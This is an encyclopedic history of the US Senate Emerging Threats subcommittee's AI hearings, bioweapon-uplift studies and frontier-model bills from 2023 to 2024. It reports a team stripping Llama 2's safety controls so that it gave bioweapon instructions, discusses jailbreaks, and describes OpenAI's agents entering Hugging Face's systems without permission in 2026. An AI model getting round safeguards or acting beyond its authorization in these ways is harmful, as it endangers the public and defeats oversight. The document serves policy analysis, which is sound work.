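# The US Senate Emerging Threats Subcommittee and AI risk, 2023–2024

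## The subcommittee, its nine hearings and the full committee's work on government AI

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight was one of three subcommittees of the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from 2021 to 2024. Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, chaired it throughout. In the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025, its senior Republican was Mitt Romney of Utah. The subcommittee held nine hearings in those two years, and only one, on 19 September 2023, was mainly about AI and other advanced technology. Romney and three other senators later drew partly on that hearing for a proposal about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The full committee, chaired by Gary Peters of Michigan, handled the separate subject of how federal agencies buy and use AI.

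### Powers, jurisdiction and members

A Senate hearing gathers evidence in public. In the 118th Congress, the rules let the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its subcommittees hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena people or documents, according to the committee's official report, *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025). Their inquiries could cover private companies as well as government offices. But a hearing cannot change the law or order an agency to act, so its effect depends on what senators, officials and the press do with the testimony.

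The chair comes from the majority party and decides which hearings to hold. The ranking member is the senior member of the minority party and speaks for that side, including on its choice of witnesses. Bills are handled separately from hearings. The Senate refers each new bill to a committee, which can ignore it, amend it or vote to "report" it, which puts it on the Senate's calendar to wait for a floor vote that may never happen. Most bills don't get through all these steps. In the 118th Congress, the Senate referred 568 bills to the full committee, and the committee reported 169 measures. 97 of the measures it received became law, including 68 that named post offices.

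The activity report's chapter on the subcommittee lists hearings as well as studies by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but no legislation. Members who wanted a law had to write their own bills and get them through a full committee.

The subcommittee's jurisdiction covered waste and fraud in federal spending, the modernization of federal information technology, and the country's readiness for emerging threats. The listed threats included terrorism, "disruptive technologies", disinformation, climate change, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks. AI falls under disruptive technologies and bears on several of the other items. Seven senators sat on the subcommittee in 2023–2024. Hassan's side included the Democrats Jacky Rosen of Nevada and Jon Ossoff of Georgia and the independent Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona. Romney's Republican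 colleagues were James Lankford of Oklahoma and Rick Scott of Florida. Romney had replaced Rand Paul of Kentucky, who became ranking member of the full committee, as the subcommittee's ranking member.

### The nine hearings

| Date | Subject | Who testified |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2023 | Lessons of the Boston Marathon bombings after ten years | Three specialists in policing, security and emergency response |
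| 31 May 2023 | Old IT systems at the Department of Homeland Security | Three of the department's chief information officers and a GAO director |
| 14 June 2023 | GAO's 2023 report on overlapping federal programs | The head of GAO |
| 21 August 2023 | Cyberattacks on schools (held in New Hampshire) | Federal, state and school officials |
| 19 September 2023 | Advanced technology and national security | Three researchers from policy institutes |
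| 14 November 2023 | Fraud in COVID-era spending | Three inspectors general and a GAO director |
| 20 March 2024 | International cooperation against fentanyl | Three experts from outside government |
| 10 April 2024 | Enforcement of export controls | Officials from Justice, Commerce and Homeland Security |
| 15 May 2024 | GAO's 2024 report on overlapping federal programs | The head of GAO |

The nine hearings include the August event, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Archive of Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Spending Oversight* labels a roundtable. None of the nine was devoted to the government's own use of AI.

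The hearing of 31 May 2023 came closest to the subject of government AI, since agencies need working data systems before they can run AI on them. Witnesses discussed what would happen if the aging systems that support the department's main duties failed. GAO and the department's inspector general wanted better project management, stronger cybersecurity and a more skilled IT workforce. Two weeks earlier, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, had told the full committee about a doctoral student in AI who gave up on government work. The student's agency ran decades-old software and lacked the graphics processors needed for AI work.

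The subcommittee's hearing on 10 April 2024 covered export controls, the rules that keep sensitive American technology from rival states. These matter for AI because developers train large models on advanced chips that the United States restricts. The Commerce Department used the hearing to announce new restrictions, according to *Senator Hassan Leads Hearing on Strengthening National Security Through Export Control Enforcement*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Kevin Kurland, the department's deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement, said that its "entity list" of restricted foreign firms already included more than 800 Chinese companies. The department was about to add six more. Four had been involved in providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs, and the other two, along with firms in the United Arab Emirates, had supplied parts for Russian and Iranian drones.

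Hassan replied that Congress needed to know what such firms were doing to decide its next steps. She also asked Eun Young Choi of the Justice Department whether the department would post staff in places where evasion was common, such as the Emirates. Choi stressed the need for more resources to build relationships with foreign partners. The discussion covered chips as contraband, alongside drone parts, and focused on the narrower question of how to catch the people who move them, rather than what anyone might do with the AI models that the chips make possible.

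Hassan and Romney had introduced a bill of their own that week, the Export Controls Enforcement Improvement Act. Two of the GAO reports that the subcommittee had requested, both on advanced technology, came out late in 2024. The first, dated 21 November, covered the threat that quantum computers pose to cybersecurity, and its title called for leadership to "fully define" the government's strategy. The second, dated 2 December, a month before the Congress ended, covered the Commerce Department's rules on advanced semiconductors and its steps to address compliance problems.

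### Peters's hearings on AI

Peters opened his series on 8 March 2023 by asking what Congress should do to gain AI's benefits while limiting its risks. The hearing began with a dispute over whether the psychologist Jordan Peterson could testify by video, as Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, standing in for Paul as ranking member, had wanted. Peters answered that the request had arrived at 8 p.m. the previous Friday, that every witness had to appear in person after a staff interview, and that Peterson was welcome at a later hearing. Johnson called this a partisan block, read parts of Peterson's statement aloud and announced that Republicans would stay away. The printed record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists Johnson as the only Republican among the senators who made statements.

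The three witnesses who did testify raised different concerns. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, spoke about automated decisions that hurt ordinary people. A fraud-detection system in Michigan had wrongly flagged up to 40,000 unemployment claims, and some claimants lost wages or went bankrupt. A reporter who answered an automated job interview in German was still rated a 73 percent match. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, explained why such errors are hard to catch. Machine learning produces an algorithm that nobody wrote line by line, so its makers may not know how it works or when it fails. He wanted Congress to require testing, protection against discrimination and human supervision in both private companies and government.

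Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, spoke instead about national security. He warned the full committee that AI could help people build new cyber weapons, spread disinformation on a large scale and design advanced biological weapons. His eight proposals included a regulatory framework for AI, more spending on biodefense, and possible requirements to track where high-performance computing hardware goes and how it is used. A RAND colleague, Jeff Alstott, testified before Hassan's subcommittee six months later. After Matheny's testimony, the full committee's own hearings turned to government operations.

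The full committee turned to government AI on 16 May 2023. In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) asked how AI could help agencies serve the public and what pitfalls they should watch for. Ho (2023) gave the most specific answer in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector*. Ho and colleagues had checked whether agencies were obeying existing orders and laws on AI, and found that 88 percent had failed to submit required AI plans. The government's personnel office was almost a year late with a forecast of how many AI staff agencies would need. Fewer than 2 percent of new AI PhDs went into government, compared with 65 percent into industry.

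Ho saw a role for AI in government agencies. In a pilot at the Social Security Administration, which decides disability claims, software grouped similar cases so that staff could learn one area of law at a time. The agency reported 12 percent shorter processing times, and judges returned 7.5 percent fewer cases to its attorneys. But Ho complained that agencies lacked leadership, strategic planning and technical staff, and urged Congress to give every agency a chief AI officer with real authority.

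Hassan took part in this hearing as a member of the full committee. She asked Lynne Parker, the first director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office, about the office's vacant directorship, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Hassan questions artificial intelligence leaders on the government's role* (2023). Parker had left in August 2022 and nobody had replaced her. Parker told Hassan that filling the post was imperative.

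The full committee's hearing of 14 September 2023, five days before the subcommittee's own AI hearing, was about how agencies buy AI. Peters said in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024) that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. He argued that the government is such a large customer that its buying rules could set standards for private industry too. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University said that agencies often shop for AI before they have defined the problem or checked that AI is the right tool for it. He said that designing a system takes hundreds or sometimes thousands of choices, and that agencies too often leave these to the vendor, whose values then shape the result. He recommended buying AI for specific uses and creating common contract templates for agencies,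 since none existed yet.

Unlike the other speakers, Paul used his opening statement to warn about government itself. He argued that agencies were already pressing social media companies to remove posts and would do so far more efficiently with AI. His concern complicates the other speakers' proposals, because better training and equipment would also make an agency more capable of censorship if its leaders wanted to use it that way.

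According to the committee's activity report, Peters held three hearings in 2023 on the purchase and use of AI in government. The report's list of hearings includes a fourth that year, "The Philosophy of AI", on 8 November. The count of three may exclude it because its subject was broader, although the March hearing was nearly as broad. The November witnesses were the economist Daron Acemoglu, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the legal scholar Margaret Hu. Adkins (2023) reported in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* that they drew on the history of earlier technologies and urged Congress to regulate, so as not to repeat past failures to rein in powerful inventions. A fifth hearing, on 10 January 2024, returned to public services. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that witnesses said agencies must first strengthen the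 workforce that handles AI.

### Three bills on government AI

Peters turned much of this material into legislation. Three of the bills covered, respectively, decisions about individuals, leadership inside agencies and purchasing.

Senator Gary Peters introduced the Transparent Automated Governance (TAG) Act in June 2023 with the Republicans Mike Braun and James Lankford. The bill called for guidance requiring agencies to tell people when they were dealing with certain automated systems, and when such a system had helped make a "critical decision" about them. Anyone who received an unfavourable decision would be able to appeal to a human reviewer, according to Peters's office in *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Require Transparency of Federal Government's Use*. MeriTalk reported that the committee approved the bill by ten votes to one on 14 June.

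Peters and the Texas Republican John Cornyn introduced the AI LEAD Act in July 2023. It would have put a chief AI officer in every agency, created a council where those officers could coordinate, and required each agency to have an AI strategy and a board of senior officials to oversee it. The bill was close to what Ho had asked for in May, though a federal advisory committee had also recommended such officers. According to the activity report, the bill reached the Senate calendar in December 2024, but the U.S. Senate's *S. 2293* (2024), the printed bill, and the index to the Congressional Record both give the date as 10 September 2024.

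Peters then wrote the PREPARED for AI Act with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. It was the bill that most closely matched the concerns raised at the purchasing hearing. It would have required agencies to assess and address the risks of an AI system before buying or deploying it, and would have let them run pilot programs to test more flexible ways of buying. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee filed its report, *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment* (2024), on 16 December 2024, which left the full Senate, the House and the president less than three weeks to act.

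None of the three became law. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the *TAG Act* as defunct. Several of the ideas survived as instructions from the White House budget office. Its memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 directed agencies to appoint chief AI officers. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, which kept the officers and called for human review and appeals where AI decisions harm people. A companion memorandum covered purchasing. A later administration can withdraw such memoranda without asking Congress, so they are easier to undo than a statute.

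### The successor from 2025

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Paul became chairman of the full committee. The Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census replaced Hassan's subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs it, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, is the ranking member. Rick Scott is the only one of the seven members of Hassan's subcommittee in 2023–2024 who sits on the new one.

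Despite its name, the new subcommittee has taken up AI. On 30 September 2026 it held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had entered the computers of the AI platform Hugging Face without permission. Liu (2026) wrote in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the break-in "loomed large" over the session. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation to testify.

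Hawley wanted the makers of AI agents to pay for the damage their products cause. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said criminal liability would be difficult because hacking laws can require proof of intent, a test that lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*). Ohm favored strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm whether or not anyone can show fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, wanted mandatory evaluations by embedded testers while companies are still developing their models and using them internally.

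Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the panel put more weight on keeping ahead of China. The Democrats pressed for mandatory safety standards, and Kim said voluntary commitments from the companies would not be enough.

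## The hearing of 19 September 2023 on advanced technology and national security

The subcommittee's only hearing mainly about AI lasted an hour and a half. *Advanced Technology* (2023), the printed record from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists five senators as present, but only Hassan, Romney and James Lankford asked questions. The three witnesses had all worked on technology for the federal government before moving to research institutes. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had directed strategy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Jeff Alstott, of RAND, had held technology posts at the White House. Dewey Murdick, who ran Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security.

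Hassan, the chair, said that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps terrorists build unconventional weapons. Romney, the ranking member, was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. Because both put the dangers first, they had little to argue about, and the main disagreement of the afternoon was between two of the witnesses.

### Cheaper drones and pathogens

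Allen argued that some dangerous activities were once possible only for governments because they required so much money and so many experts. This is still true of nuclear weapons, but not of drones. During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016, the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month, about 100 of them to drop explosives, with drones that typically cost $650. Allen wrote in *Advanced Technology* (2023) that the United States did not yet have a significant problem with drone terrorism, but ransomware had also been technically possible long before criminals widely adopted it.

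Hassan asked whether the government was investing enough in defenses. Allen replied that many counter-drone systems attack the radio link between the pilot and the aircraft, but both armies in Ukraine were turning to drones that fly without that link. He said much of the equipment that the Department of Homeland Security had been buying would not stop those drones.

Allen's second example was pathogens. The American bioweapons program of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people and cost $40 million (about $690 million in 2023 money). Its planners thought this was roughly the smallest size that could work. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with a handful of trained staff, although its attacks failed. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR have since made it possible for amateurs to alter the genes of viruses.

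Little of this depends on AI, but Allen connected the two later, in answer to a question. American biosecurity rules rely on lists of known pathogens, and AI could help someone design a pathogen that isn't listed. Allen wanted the government to fund research on how DNA suppliers could recognize dangerous sequences that nobody had made before. Allen's third example was deepfakes. The prepared statement also called for licenses for the most advanced AI models and for know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to identify and vet buyers of computing power for such models.

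### Alstott's six proposals

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) testified that existing AI models could help terrorists conceive, design and carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. Without safeguards, Alstott said, better models would lower the barriers until one person could kill millions. Machines that make DNA to order were also becoming cheaper.

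The statement built on Matheny's earlier testimony to Congress for RAND. But Alstott's proposals were more exact. They followed an AI system from the chips it trains on to its release, then turned to the DNA that an attacker would need:

1. Owners of very large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, would report them to the government, secure them against hackers, and vet anyone running a computation large enough to train a powerful AI.
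2. Developers of powerful AI would protect their models from theft and leaks during and after training. The duty could begin at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a count of the total arithmetic involved.
3. Independent assessors would judge whether a frontier model, or its spread, threatened national security. They would do so before training, at intervals during it and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. A model that failed could be held back until its developer fixed the problem.
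4. The government would create a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies could share safety and security problems and work on solutions.
5. Providers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, would have to know who their customers were.
6. Providers would screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs (the paired units that make up DNA), for its potential to cause disease. The government would support a shared screening system and keep it up to date.

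The threshold in the second proposal was several times the computation used for any AI system that existed at the time, so the duty would not have applied to any model on the market. The DNA rules would have affected existing businesses immediately. Alstott expected the whole package to help American companies by making their products more reliable, but he did not estimate the cost of compliance.

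Part of this agenda later gained industry support. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft wrote to Congress about safeguards against bioweapons, according to Fortune (2026). The letter included a measure on the materials that suppliers sell, meant to help biosecurity investigations.

### The dispute over biological weapons

Murdick (2023) advised senators to rank threats by asking which technologies exist now or will soon, how much harm each could do, whether the government already has the powers to respond, and how it would notice if the answers changed. By that test, Murdick wrote, recent coverage of chatbots and pandemics might exaggerate the threat. Someone seeking to do harm could already find scientific protocols online and learn basic laboratory technique from YouTube. Chatbots made this information more convenient to gather, but Murdick did not think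 they greatly changed the threat.

Alstott thought information was the main barrier to making a biological weapon. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs fissile material, whereas a contagious virus multiplies in its victims' cells. Alstott therefore wanted to protect the technical knowledge. Murdick thought that knowledge was already available and wanted to control physical materials instead. He also wanted Congress to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which federal guidance from 2010 only asked them to do, and Alstott agreed.

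Their views of information are hard to reconcile. If information were both the last barrier to biological attacks and easy to get, such attacks should be more common. According to Fortune, biological agents account for just 0.02 percent of historical terrorist attacks. Perhaps very few people want to start a pandemic, or perhaps the work takes a practical skill that people don't pick up by reading. If it does take such a skill, the useful test is whether AI makes people better at the work.

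Hassan brought up a case from the week before, when technology executives and advocates met senators at a closed-door forum on AI on 13 September. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told the forum that a team had used $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 model, which then gave instructions for developing a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, replied that anyone could find that information on the internet. Two unnamed people familiar with the meeting described the exchange in a Washington Post report that the Press Herald reprinted. Meta declined to comment. In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards, and defended open-source AI as a way to spread access to the technology.

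Zuckerberg's retort was much the same as Murdick's argument. It addresses the concern about the information Llama 2 could provide in 2023, but not the concern about control over the model. Hassan called the episode a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give answers that its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are worded prompts that a company can try to counter on its own servers. Harris described the removal of safeguards from a model that anyone could download, which is more lasting because Meta could not recall the downloaded copies. The Post's account does not mention any check on whether the instructions would have worked.

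### What experiments have found

Hassan asked Alstott whether terrorists could use AI to develop modified biological or chemical weapons. Alstott said yes, but added that researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND had not finished its experiment comparing teams that had AI with teams that did not, and Alstott would not discuss interim results.

RAND published the outcome on 25 January 2024 in a newsletter, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had organized 15 teams of three people to play groups such as a doomsday cult planning a biological attack. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work each, to write a plan. Twelve of the teams covered four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI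 model. Three extra teams with little biological experience also had a model, so 11 teams used AI and four did not.

Four experts in biology and four in security rated the plans' biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O) from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the ratings into a viability score using the geometric mean, √(B × O), which suits the subject because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan rated 9 for biology and 1 for operations would score 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

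Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without AI. All the plans scored between "untenable" and "problematic", according to a forum summary, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*.

This was weak support for Alstott's claim about existing models, and it came from his own institution. The experiment had only four teams for comparison, and Mouton and colleagues thought that who was on each team probably mattered much more than access to AI. A modest benefit from AI would therefore have been hard to detect. The researchers used models from the summer of 2023 and did not measure how far those models were from being useful. Walsh (2024) added that RAND may have overstated its conclusion, since the teams only planned attacks and did not have to grow anything.

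In 2025 RAND published a more worrying assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They wanted better tests of whether a model could take someone through the most important steps.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a larger laboratory experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so refusals are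 unlikely to explain the result.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also generally got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

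For beginners using the models of mid-2025, the evidence favors Murdick. It is less reassuring about later models or people with some training. Aum Shinrikyo had members with scientific educations, and a model that can't replace basic skill might still help someone who already has it. Alstott's forecast was about models that did not yet exist, and a trial from 2025 can't show whether it was right.

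### Murdick's forecast on cyberattacks

When Hassan asked about terrorists and other non-state groups, Murdick said he expected many of the threats to appear in cybersecurity. AI runs on computer systems, so each new use of it gives attackers another target. The people best at cybersecurity are often tinkerers rather than scientists with doctorates, and Murdick wanted the government to hire more of them.

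Murdick was thinking of human attackers, and he expected near-future AI to work alongside people and respond to their prompts. AI agents carried out the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face themselves.

### Hassan's proposal for safe hardware

Hassan worried that jailbreaks might also help drug traffickers design variants of fentanyl that fall outside existing laws. Alstott, who claimed only adjacent knowledge of the subject, said that anyone developing such variants would want to use AI models.

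Hassan was working on a framework for research into AI that criminals could not easily abuse and that would not easily behave in unexpected, harmful ways. In the long term, Hassan wanted the law to restrict all AI hardware to running such "fundamentally safe" systems. The protection would be built into the chip, where a user with $800 could not remove it.

Murdick supported federal spending on the research and said the hardware might be possible, but knew of no clear way to build it because the basic research had yet to be done. A chip that runs only safe systems first needs a way to identify them, and Alstott had just testified that the science of testing powerful AI for dangerous capabilities was in its infancy. As a step the government could take sooner, Murdick suggested licensing people to use certain models once they had learned when to trust the system, as states license drivers.

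Hassan later asked Alstott which research might make AI fundamentally safer. Alstott chose mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it represents concepts, plans and makes decisions. Alstott, a former neuroscientist, compared it to brain research without surgery. Interpretability could eventually support firm claims about what a model will and won't do. But Alstott warned that safety methods will fail over the long term if they don't keep pace with the models.

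### Who should be in charge

Romney said the testimony had done nothing to calm anyone's nerves. He had understood perhaps half of the recommendations and thought it unrealistic to expect Congress to write the technical rules itself. He said a chief executive facing several threats would first put someone in charge, then have that person hire experts on each threat. He asked who that should be in the federal government, and how much time there was.

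Allen began with electricity, which caused constant fires and electrocutions until companies and agencies worked to make it safe. He said the government lacked the people to do the same for AI. His old office at the Pentagon had permission for 100 staff, but the military sent people who might know nothing about AI, and there was no course to train them. At the end of the hearing, Allen apologized to Romney for not having fully answered his question and tried again. He said existing regulators could handle AI built for one purpose, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images, but were poorly suited to a system like ChatGPT, which would advise on medicine, money and submarine design. He said Congress should consider a new agency or a new office inside an existing one, and that he had just hired staff to work out the details.

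Alstott gave the most direct answer, saying that existing agencies could in principle handle most AI, as the Department of Transportation could with self-driving cars. But Alstott said no part of government had clear authority to stop someone from releasing a system that would predictably get millions of people killed. Congress could give that power to an independent agency or to the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Alstott cared less about which one it chose than about whether the office could understand the technology and block a release.

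Murdick wanted to start by gathering information. Companies and agencies would report incidents in which AI caused harm, under a mix of voluntary and mandatory rules, and the government would strengthen outside auditing and catalog the powers its agencies already had. Murdick said any new body should start small and get more money as it reached clear milestones, having seen some new organizations make mistakes because they received too much money at once and others run short because nobody raised their budgets. Murdick considered collecting reports of harm urgent, but said there was probably some time before anything like Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, could arrive.

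Murdick's approach suits fraud or faulty products, where the damage is limited and regulators can learn from each case. It is a poor fit for pandemics because the first report might come after the disaster. Alstott's approach could in theory prevent a pandemic, but the office would need reliable tests to know which models to block, and those tests weren't ready.

Romney (2023) had also asked in a written statement whether letting open-source models spread was compatible with national security. No witness addressed that question directly, though Alstott warned that nobody can really stop a model from spreading once its developer publishes it online.

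### "Responsible AI" and government data

Lankford asked the witnesses what "responsible AI" meant. The senator kept hearing the phrase, and Congress would have to define it to write a law. Alstott compared it to talking about responsible cars or rockets. Physics has no category of responsible rocket launches, Alstott said, and regulators simply approve those that point away from people's houses. Alstott said Congress should likewise name the harms it cared about, starting with the largest threats to national security and public safety. Lankford wanted to start from a set of values and build on it, rather than set boundaries around the technology. Murdick advised asking what a particular system was supposed to accomplish, which would make the question much easier to answer.

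Lankford then turned to the data that companies want from the government. Agencies scan vehicles, travelers and cargo, and could use AI trained on those scans to improve border screening. He wanted to know who would own the data after an agency gave it to a company, and whether the company could reuse or resell it.

Murdick recalled a Homeland Security contract whose drafters had forgotten to say that the government owned its data, so the department paid every time it extracted any. He suggested a "data trust", whose managers would have a legal duty to act in the interest of the people described in the data. Allen doubted that one rule could work for all data, because some should stay secret, some should go to selected contractors and some should be free to all. He said officials needed training and the flexibility to decide case by case. Lankford said that "bureaucratic flexibility" alarmed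 him, because a company might receive the data for a good purpose and a Chinese subsidiary might then buy into the company.

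## The Romney framework on extreme AI risks and the bill that followed

In a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 16 April, Romney and three colleagues called for a permanent system to guard against "extreme risks", meaning AI help in developing biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. Seven months earlier, Romney had told the witnesses that Congress could not write technical rules for AI, but the letter outlined some. The other signatories were Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Angus King, a Maine independent. They wrote to Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and the three senators working with him on AI legislation.

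The senators cited the September hearing for two claims: that advanced models could help people create extreme threats, and that the government might lack the authority to respond. They named only Alstott in their footnote and left out Murdick's doubts, though they conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online. They worried about a single tool that would gather it for people with no expertise. They also cited RAND's 2023 report on its experiment with attack planners, but not the final result of January 2024, which showed no significant difference between teams with and without AI.

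### Which models the framework covered

The attached framework applied only to models that met two conditions. The first was that training had to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 already required developers to report models above this threshold. Alstott had suggested the same number a month before the order.

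The model also had to be either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. This condition concerned the model's purpose rather than how dangerous it was. Because a model had to meet both conditions, a specialized tool for designing viruses would have escaped the rules if its training fell below the threshold.

Counting operations has a practical advantage, because a developer can estimate the total before training begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, would have preferred thresholds based on what models can do. But in its reply to Romney, MIRI (2024) acknowledged that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training.

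### From computing power to a licence

The framework's first requirements were for companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI. These companies would have to report large purchases or heavy use to a federal overseer and check the identity of their customers, especially foreign ones.

Developers would notify the overseer before training a frontier model. They would have to build in safeguards against the four kinds of weapon and protect the model from theft and leaks. After training, the model would undergo an evaluation limited to whether its safeguards against the four risks were good enough. The developer would need a licence to release it.

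Licences would come in tiers. A developer might get permission to publish a low-risk model as open source, but have to restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use.

The senators left open Romney's question about who should be in charge and offered four choices: a new body drawn from several agencies, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a new agency. The model for the first was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security threats. Alstott had also suggested the Department of Homeland Security, but the senators did not include it.

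Alstott wanted independent assessors to examine a frontier model before training, at intervals during it and before release. The framework kept only the check before release. The government would have been told that training was about to start, but no one would have had a clear power to stop it. The framework also omitted Alstott's rules for DNA suppliers, the one part of his plan that Murdick had supported at the hearing.

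### The bill

The senators asked for comments by 17 May 2024 and spent the rest of the year turning the framework into a bill. Hassan joined them as a sponsor, and they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December. The bill kept the 10^26 threshold and added radiological weapons, such as dirty bombs, to the list of risks.

The bill settled on the Commerce Department, which would house an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office with a Senate-confirmed under secretary and a budget authorization of $50 million. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy, would each lend the office at least one employee. The office could also hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointments and pay, which might have eased the staffing problems Allen described at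 the hearing.

Under the bill, owners of very large data centers would have to report the centers' locations. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a center of that size could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, while at 40 percent it would need about a month. Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to identify their foreign customers but not their domestic ones.

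A developer that wanted to release a covered model would first test it using an evaluation designed by the new office. Senator Maggie Hassan's office called this a "take-home test" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The test would compare the model's dangerous outputs with a "baseline risk", defined as what a person could do without a covered frontier model. RAND's planning exercise and the later laboratory trial with novices made much the same comparison, though the bill did not require the test to involve human volunteers.

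The developer would send its results to the office along with written notice that it planned to release the model. The under secretary could then open a review and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. If the safeguards proved too weak, the under secretary could prohibit the release, but would have to explain why. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

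The bill's main change from the framework was that the government had to act to stop a model's release, whereas a developer that needs a licence cannot release its model until the government agrees. Hassan's office described the bill's approach as a "presumption of approval", a phrase that does not appear in the bill.

The presumption may have been stronger than the sponsors intended. The bill did not expressly require a developer to wait out the 90 days, although the secretary of commerce could set timelines by regulation. Without such a rule, a developer could arguably have given notice and published its model the same day, and if the model was open-source, a prohibition two months later would have come too late.

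Under the bill, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison, and companies that broke other requirements would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

| | Alstott, September 2023 | Framework, April 2024 | Bill, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Independent assessment | Notice to the overseer | No notice or assessment |
| During training | Assessments at intervals | Safeguards and security standards | Safeguards and security standards |
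| Before release | Independent assessment | Evaluation and licence | Developer's own test, then a possible government review |
| Computing power | Cluster owners report and vet large users | Sellers report large customers and vet them | Data-center owners report; sellers vet foreign customers |
| Synthetic DNA | Suppliers vet customers and screen orders | No rules | No rules |

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, where Hassan's subcommittee had no authority. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later. Romney left the Senate at the same time, and news coverage since then gives no sign that the other sponsors have reintroduced it.

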